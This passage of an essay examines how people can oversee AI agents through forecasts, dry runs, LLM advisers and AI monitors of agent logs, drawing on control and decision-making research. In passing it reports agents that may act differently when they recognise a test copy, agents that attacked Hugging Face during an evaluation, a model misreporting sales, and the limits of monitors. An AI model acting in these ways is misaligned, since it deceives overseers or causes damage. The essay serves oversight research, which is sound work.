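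Remote control adds a delay that skill cannot remove. If an underwater vehicle is 1.5 kilometers away, a sound signal takes about a second to travel each way. If the camera also needs 8 seconds to scan a picture, at least 10 seconds pass between the start of the scan and the arrival of the operator's response at the vehicle. The operator can move the vehicle a little, stop and wait for the next picture, which is safe but slow.

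When the picture from a remote vehicle arrives late, a predictive display can draw the vehicle's estimated present position on it. *Display aids for remote control of untethered undersea vehicles* (Verplank, 1978) reports simulation experiments in which people with such a display could control the vehicle well under conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. In an earlier simulation of a lunar vehicle, reviewed by Goillau, people drove about as well as they did with no delay when the display predicted ahead by exactly the transmission delay.

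These gains are large, and several come from tasks with the kind of delay that causes overseers trouble. But the vehicles obeyed known physical laws, and people controlled them directly. The displays rarely had to predict more than seconds or minutes ahead.

### Smaller gains in schedules and busy control rooms

Results are less consistent when people have more to manage. Goillau describes two experiments by Rouse in which people guided simulated aircraft to a runway, with a display of each aircraft's path for the next 20 seconds. The display improved their performance when they guided one aircraft but made no significant difference when they guided three. They eventually used it only to check their decisions and ignored it when overloaded. An overseer with six AI agents and a forecast for each might use the forecasts the same way.

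A what-if system at a British steelworks let schedulers try out different schedules on a model of the plant. Their job was to assign hot steel ingots to heating pits so that a rolling mill never ran short. In simulation, using the system raised the number of ingots rolled per shift by 10.5%, but in field trials output rose only very slightly.

The schedulers often had to abandon their plans because steel didn't arrive and pits didn't become free when the model predicted. The delays came partly from breakdowns, which the simulation had included, and partly from neighboring departments that coordinated badly and passed on decisions slowly. In the simulation, members of the research team had played those departments. The model of the pits may have been good, but it depended on forecasts of what other people would do.

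Laios studied this problem with a laboratory version of the same task. When eight people knew exactly when ingots would arrive, a predictive planning display significantly improved their schedules. When he made the arrival times moderately uncertain, average scores were still better with the display, but individual results varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant.

In a later experiment, Laios replaced the single estimated arrival time with the interval in which the ingot would arrive, and schedules improved significantly. Making the intervals about 20% narrower did not improve schedules further. Eight people are too few to settle how best to show uncertainty, but the result suggests that showing a realistic range can help more than making the estimate somewhat better. In the tank example, a display that showed a peak between 100 and 105 would have prompted the operator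 to open the valve earlier.

The evidence on decision aids in microworlds is mixed too. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviewed 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997 and concluded that the value of most such aids was still in dispute. One of those experiments, *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (1993), put people in charge of simulated software projects. People who saw only the results of their decisions did poorly. Those given feedforward (guidance before they decide) did better, and those given cognitive feedback (information about how the parts of the task relate and how they have been making decisions) did best.

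In a microworld experiment published in 2005, Gonzalez also found that feedforward produced a lasting improvement in learning, while seeing results alone had no effect. Neither experiment tested a predicted path, but both suggest that the refund manager is unlikely to learn to control the operation just by watching its totals on a better dashboard.

### Previews and dry runs of an agent's actions

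An overseer of AI agents can look ahead in several ways. A preview shows what an agent intends to do, such as the lines of a program it will change. In a dry run, the agent carries out the task in a copy of the environment, where it can't affect anything real. A learned model, trained on past records, predicts what an action will lead to.

Suppose the refund manager wants to raise the limit below which the agent may pay without consulting her from 40 to 50 euros.

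| Aid | What she can see before the change | What she can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The new rule and the waiting claims it would cover | How the agent will judge those claims |
| Dry run | A copy of the agent's verdicts on last month's claims under the new rule | Claims that people will file because of the rule |
| Learned model | A forecast of claims and payments over the next months | Behavior unlike anything in the past records |

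Suppose the copy pays 60 claims that she refused last month, averaging 45 euros each. In the dry run, the change then costs 2,700 euros a month. But if a fraud ring already files 200 claims a month for 39 euros each, it may start asking for 49, which would cost another 2,000 euros a month. A dry run on old claims can't show this, because the ring made those claims under the old limit.

A copy of the agent is an unusually good model of a controller. The steelworks had nothing comparable for its neighboring departments. Still, the copy's decisions can vary between identical runs, so the manager should repeat the dry run and look at the spread of results, as Laios's schedulers looked at an interval. If the copies pay between 40 and 110 extra claims, the average of 60 alone would make her too confident.

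The dry run also becomes outdated if the supplier updates the model before the real run, and it will mislead her if the agent recognizes the copy as a test and behaves differently there. The copy must also be properly isolated, because agents can do real damage during a test, as they did when agents taking part in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face.

When an AI agent asks for permission, it gives the user a preview of a single action. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command they were shown this way, so seeing the next action is not enough to make people catch a bad one. Claude Code users reject plans more often than single commands, but this doesn't show that they find more errors in plans, because they may just want the agent to do something else.

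A dry run could add a command's predicted consequences to the approval request. People would probably find "this will delete 4,212 files, 3,900 of them changed this week" harder to approve out of habit than a folder name, which is easy to skim past, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. A fair test would show one group the command and another the command with its predicted consequences, then count how many harmful and harmless actions each group stopped. It should include some wrong predictions, because people who have learned to trust the predictions might approve a harmful action that is shown as safe.

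The steelworks and aircraft studies suggest that such a test should also run for a full working day with several agents, because people might read the first ten forecasts and ignore the next hundred. Setting up and comparing dry runs takes time, so what-if simulation is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as setting a new payment limit, than to emergencies.

### When the forecast is wrong where it matters most

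The main objection to all these aids is that the model may fail when the overseer most needs it, because its builders can only fit it to what they have already seen. The refund forecast will probably be accurate in an ordinary month, when the manager could do without it. But when a fraud ring appears or an update changes the agent, the forecast will still be based on how the operation worked before.

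Warner cites experiments by Bernotat and by Kelley in which people controlled a system better with predictions from an inaccurate model than with no predictions. Kelley also found that a less accurate model was useful over a shorter period and that people took longer to learn to use it. Warner adds that frequent updating makes errors easier to tolerate, and that rough forecasts are often good enough when the target is still far away.

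This answers the objection better for vehicles than for AI agents. A submarine that responds a little more slowly than its model still behaves much as predicted, and the pilot sees the error within seconds. The manager's forecast of empty parcels has to cover three weeks, during which the agent, its instructions and its customers may all change. If the forecast gets the direction of change wrong, it could make her less careful than she would be without it.

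A failed forecast is informative because it may show that the system no longer follows the laws in the model. Kelley and Prosin developed displays that compare earlier predictions with what happened. Goillau reports that, in their simulations, people could judge more quickly and accurately how much a system had changed when they had such a display. He knew of no practical use of it by 1978.

In the tank example, the level after 1 minute is 93 instead of 92. If the display corrects the rate to 3 to account for the difference, it immediately predicts a peak of 105, 4 minutes before the uncorrected display does. The operator can't make the valve work any faster, but she has over 2 minutes to start a spare pump or warn someone before the level passes 100. If the gauge normally fluctuates by 2, she has less time, because a difference of 1 could be noise and she must wait for a larger one.

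The refund manager gets a warning in time only if she forecasts something she can check soon. A forecast of empty parcels takes too long to check, but she could predict the number of claims tomorrow and run a copy of the tested version of the agent on the same claims as the live one. If far more claims arrive than predicted, customers' behavior has probably changed. If the two versions' decisions differ by more than their usual random variation, the live agent has probably changed. A single forecast of the total payout would combine these causes and might miss both if their effects canceled out.

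She must also keep the old model. Many forecasting programs refit themselves to the latest data, which keeps their predictions close to the results even during a slow drift. As with a moving baseline, their errors would then be too small to reveal the drift. The shop could use the refitted model to plan its budget and a frozen copy of the old one to detect change.

A failed forecast is stronger evidence that the model is wrong than a correct forecast is that it is right. Suppose the agent skips its fraud check only for small claims from customers who threaten a bad review. Until someone makes such a claim, every forecast will match what the agent does, even if the model leaves out this exception. When a forecast fails, the manager should also stop relying on what-if simulations that use the same model until she knows why. In the meantime, she can choose a measure whose main effect she can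 predict without a model, such as holding every payment for a day.

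## Language model assistants as correctives for human errors

If the refund manager can't build a forecast herself, she could ask a language model to build one, or show it her weekly report and ask what to do. Suppose it is week 2 of the earlier example with late reports. The agent was overpaying by 100 euros a day, and the manager's two 50-euro corrections have already eliminated the error, but her report is three weeks old and still shows 100. A third correction would make the agent underpay by 50 euros a day. An assistant could play four roles here.

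| Role | What the assistant does in week 2 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the answer | Advises her to leave the rules alone | It forgets the earlier corrections, as she might |
| Prompting reflection | Asks how old the figures are and what she has changed since | She answers the questions and still draws the wrong conclusion |
| Building a simulation | Writes a model with a three-week delay, in which she can try a third correction | The model has the wrong delay |
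| Watching the process | Reads the agent's log and reports that payments have already fallen | It reports something trivial and misses the change |

None of these roles helps much if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the person it is supposed to correct.

### Good marks in system dynamics

System dynamics is the field that models stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops. *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams* gave three models the midterm and final exam questions from a graduate course, with minimal instructions, and the course instructor graded the answers. ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 beat the class average on both exams, and DeepSeek came close to it overall. The models were relatively good at identifying stocks and flows, writing equations and describing in words how a system behaves, but weaker at drawing how a quantity changes over time.

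The models' weakness at drawing matters because drawing was the task that best exposed the correlation heuristic in people. But the models may only have had trouble producing graphs, since they could describe the behavior in words. A manager can avoid the problem by having the model write the equations and an ordinary program draw the curve.

The exam result is good evidence that current models have learned principles that many educated adults get wrong. However, a system dynamics exam identifies the kind of problem to be solved. A manager who asks "Why are we still overpaying?" may not mention that her figures are three weeks old, and without that information the assistant can't allow for the delay.

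Models also don't always apply their knowledge. When they play the beer game, they neglect orders that are already on the way. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that models in another ordering task could also lose track of goods they had ordered but not received, and sometimes mistook random variation for a real shift in demand. As long as conditions were stable, a standard ordering formula handled long delivery times more precisely than the models did.

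In *KiranaBench* (2026), language models ran a simulated neighborhood shop for a month. Some kept spending cash on goods that spoiled before they sold, and in several runs the shop eventually couldn't pay a bill. A simple script that restocked to a plan kept cash and stock roughly level. One model, LFM2.5, also reported a wrong sales figure on 27% of days, compared with 6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Neither is among the strongest current models, but an assistant that misreports sales would be a poor source for an overseer's weekly summary.

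### From a description to a simulation

To build a simulation, an assistant has to turn a description into stocks, flows and equations. In *LunaSim Copilot*, Park, Vedula and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on five such tasks and graded them against reference solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 94.6%, DeepSeek-R1 91.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 90.6% and GPT-4o 66.8%. Four of the tasks came from physics, such as a weight on a spring and a pair of stars, and the fifth was algae growth. These scores may not carry over to human behavior, such as how customers learn that refunds are easy to get, because it has no known equations like those of physics.

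The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. Graders rated the structure of Claude's projectile model as excellent, but one wrong equation for air resistance made its numbers wrong. A manager who looked only at the diagram would have approved it. The task that was hardest for most of the models was a trebuchet, a medieval catapult. All four models left the weight of the throwing arm out of the force that turns the arm, although the instructions listed the arm's mass.

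Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, gave GPT-4o three short stories from a textbook and asked which common pattern each one followed. The model always recognized two of the patterns, but it often mistook the third, in which growth runs into a limit, for one in which growth stalls because nobody invests enough. A player in MORO who made the same mistake about a herd that was running out of grass might drill more wells. GPT-4o got the pattern right once the researchers gave it definitions. Without definitions, it also tended to add more variables than the story needed.

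Both tests used language models that are now old, and the exam results suggest that newer ones would do better. But a manager still shouldn't trust a simulation just because its diagram looks sensible. She can test it by giving it last year's figures up to June and checking whether it reproduces the rest. Asking a language model to forecast directly from a diagram of causes skips this check. *Simulation and ChatGPT*, an early comparison of ChatGPT with conventional simulation, found that such forecasts missed subtler features of a system's behavior and could mislead.

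### Advice on single choices

An assistant that knows the right answer helps only if people make better decisions with it. The largest relevant experiment is reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organization. In August 2025, BIT gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US short scenarios that tend to produce known errors of judgment. Participants had either no assistant, an assistant they could click on, one they had to message before answering, or one they had to message and that replied with questions instead of answers. All three assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

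Two of the scenarios describe errors an overseer could easily make. In one, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. Money they couldn't get back should not have affected the choice. Without an assistant, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among those who had paid $300 than among those who had paid a $30 deposit. When participants had to consult the assistant that gave answers, the gap was 16 points.

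In the other, a taxi driver had taken the better of two routes, which makes drivers late 11% of the time instead of 15%. The share of people who would switch to the worse route next time was 32 points higher if the passenger had missed the flight than if the trip had gone well. The same assistant reduced this gap to 10 points. The refund manager would make this error if she dropped a good rule after one unlucky month.

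The assistant made another error worse. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive package that included print. Some also saw a decoy, print alone at the same price as the package, which makes the package look like a bargain. Adding the decoy reduced the share who chose the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without an assistant and by about 30 when people had to consult an assistant that gave answers. In BIT's own testing, the assistant could identify the decoy, explain that it pushes people toward the package, and then recommend the package anyway. When there was no decoy, it could call the high price a trick and steer people to the cheap option.

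People may have copied the answers without reasoning any better. The assistant that only asked questions did not significantly reduce the errors about the hotel or the taxi, although it made people more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma. BIT then took the assistants away and retested everyone on the hotel and magazine errors, using new scenarios about a cinema ticket and a gym membership. People who had used an assistant did not differ significantly from those who had not.

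Uneven dropout makes all these results less certain. In the group without an assistant, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the answer-giving assistant and 65% of those who had to consult the questioning one. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

More importantly for an overseer, these were single choices. Every relevant fact was on the screen, and no answer changed the next question. The same is true of the forecasting questions in *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), which found large gains. In that study, 991 people made six forecasts with one of three assistants. The two strong assistants raised accuracy by 24 to 28% compared with the third, a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. One of the strong assistants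 was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often such events usually happen, yet it helped almost as much as the other.

One unusual question strongly affected this comparison. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Flawed advice still evidently helped people, perhaps because it gave them facts or made them think longer. It would be unwise to expect the same benefit when decisions build on one another. A manager loses little from one slightly wrong forecast, but if she acts on such forecasts every week, she may cause the swings she is trying to prevent.

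Evidence for assistants that prompt reflection comes mostly from small studies. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 21 people chose investments with two assistants. One recommended funds, and the other asked for the person's own reasoning and commented on it. The assistant that asked for reasoning led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better into people's own thinking, but the one that recommended funds took less effort to use and offered more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 24 people, found that short critiques of an AI's suggestions could prompt critical thinking. Assistants that prompt reflection therefore seem worth testing, but the much larger BIT trial gives less reason for optimism.

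### Advice on a series of decisions

A few experiments come closer to an overseer's work because each decision affects the next. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, 69 people in a classroom played an inventory game with delayed feedback. On average, people using an ordering formula, or a language model that used the formula, did better than those tools did alone. The researchers concluded that people's judgment did add something, after examining whether the average could have risen merely because weak players followed the AI and strong players ignored it.

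Combining people with AI often works less well than it did in the inventory game. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes an experiment in which people using an AI scored lower than the AI did alone. They sometimes accepted its wrong answers and sometimes overruled its right ones, and they overestimated their own scores. People may have been more useful in the inventory game because it was rich in contextual information. The refund manager is most useful when she knows something the assistant doesn't, for example that a faulty batch of kettles has just gone out.

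How specific advice should be depends on whether the person will always have it. In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri had people drive a simulated electric car along a highway with uncertain traffic and decide at each exit whether and how much to charge. Some players received precise advice, such as "Exit and charge 60%", and others received a broad rule, such as to charge enough for this stretch of road and the next. Both kinds of advice came from the same optimal strategy and were generated by an algorithm, not a language model.

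In the larger of the two experiments, with 400 people, players scored 0.98 with precise advice and 0.92 with broad advice. The researchers then removed the advice. When the traffic forecasts changed, players who had seen no explanations and stayed on the same map scored 0.87 if they had received broad advice and 0.72 if they had received precise advice. On a new map, both groups scored 0.86.

Broad advice therefore had an advantage only when the situation had changed somewhat, and the evidence for this comes from groups of about 33 people. A third group, whose broad rule also mentioned worst-case traffic, did not do reliably better than the players with precise advice. In the smaller experiment, with 90 people, players who had received precise advice still did better on the familiar map after the advice stopped.

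But broad advice may work better because players who follow precise advice stay close to the best path and see little of what happens elsewhere. Students who kept the sugar factory on target likewise saw less of its other behavior. For the refund manager, precise advice would be "Don't change the limit this week", and broad advice would be "Before you correct again, subtract what you have already corrected". The broad advice would still help her after the agent or the fraud had changed.

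### Whether people become dependent on the help

A manager's ability to cope without the assistant matters because the assistant may be unavailable or wrong. An overseer also has to notice when it is wrong, which requires some skill of her own.

*Learning with AI Assistance* (2024), the experiment closest to a microworld, gave people AI help at different points in a dynamic decision-making game. The help improved their performance while they had it. Afterwards they showed no loss of skill, but the benefit did not carry over either, so the assistant seems to have taught them little.

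Results on other tasks are less reassuring. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI and then three more on their own. Those who had used the AI solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. The true gap may be smaller, because people who were bad at fractions could get through the first part with the AI's help, while more of the people without it seem to have dropped out.

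Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. People who struggle are likely to ask more often, which could explain part of the difference. But in a statistical model that separates initial ability from later change, people who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more skill. People's scores with AI help also overestimated how well they would do alone. A company that judged the refund manager by her results with an assistant could likewise overestimate her ability, and learn of it only when the assistant failed.

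The kind of help an assistant gives seems to matter. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi, Zou and Zhou, 2026) reports two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 people. Players did better on their own later if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had told them the next move. This is only a correlation, and players who wanted to learn may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Still, it fits the case for broad advice and suggests that an assistant should tell the manager that her report is three weeks old before it tells her what to do.

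Designers can also build practice into the assistance. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes assistance, such as in driving, that guides people into situations where they can learn most while keeping their performance high. A student racing driver who takes a bend well but can't recover after drifting wide would get more practice at recovering. An assistant for overseers could similarly leave the manager some already settled problems to solve by herself.

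### AI monitors that report to people

In the fourth role, the assistant reads what the agent has done and, without being asked, tells the overseer which choices to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tested how well eight models do this in software engineering. In one part, the researchers changed five documented behaviors in each program in ways that the existing tests didn't catch. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might now accept similar ones. When the models worked directly from the program files, their scores for understanding these changes ranged from about 0.13 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1.

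Another part used 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to something a coding agent did, such as deleting saved data. The monitor read only what had happened before the objection. In 34 to 55% of sessions, depending on the model, it pointed to at least one of the entries that revealed the problem. The range rose to 37 to 61% when the researchers organized the record into a graph connecting each request with the agent's actions and responses.

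Without the graph, the average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. This drop matters because people most need a monitor when the record is too long to read. The graph raised the average for the longest third to about 53%.

A monitor that flags half of the agent's important choices is better than having nobody read the log. But when it flags nothing, the manager may assume that all is well and stop checking. She could then be worse off than a manager who knew that nothing was monitoring the agent.

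The researchers also added their method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for five research tasks. In one, the tests of a connection had passed only because the program reused stored responses, and the monitor reported that nobody had tested the live connection. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five cases with the monitor and in none without it. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show whether overseers in general make better decisions with such reports.

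The test with real sessions also covers only choices to which a user objected, so it would miss harm that builds up too slowly for anyone to complain about. If the refund agent becomes more generous by 10 cents a week, its log may contain no single choice worth reporting. A cumulative sum chart can detect this drift better and much more cheaply than a language model. Once the chart raises an alarm, the language model could read claims from before and after the rise and describe how the agent's stated reasons have changed.

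### Checking the assistant

Asking a second assistant is an obvious safeguard, but it helps less if both assistants tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose each of two monitors catches 55% of an agent's important mistakes. Together they will miss only about 20% (0.45 × 0.45) if their misses are independent, but 45% if they have the same blind spots, in which case the second monitor increases confidence without catching anything more. In the trebuchet example, four models from three companies made the same omission, which is a small sign that assistants may share blind spots.

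The assistant is also an opaque, adaptive system. The manager can't see why it gives a piece of advice, and its supplier may update it overnight. If the same model runs both the agent and the assistant, one update can change both, and the assistant may then describe the agent's new behavior as reasonable. Faults in an assistant's advice are hard to notice in a single conversation. In the magazine subscription example, each participant saw only one version of the question and couldn't compare the advice with what other people received.

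This objection is strongest against assistants that only give answers. The manager can test a simulation on old data, and she can look up the log entry that a monitor cites. To check advice, she could choose past weeks for which she now knows the right decision, give the assistant only the reports she had at the time, and compare its advice with that decision. She could repeat this test after every update.

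No trial seems to have tested whether an assistant corrects errors about delay or accumulation in people who oversee AI. The inventory game comes closest, but its players placed the orders themselves instead of supervising an agent that did. A direct test could have managers oversee a simulated refund agent using reports that are three weeks old, randomly assign them one of the four kinds of assistant or none, and measure how widely payments swing. Researchers should make the assistant wrong some of the time to see whether managers notice, and eventually remove it to see whether they can oversee the agent without it.
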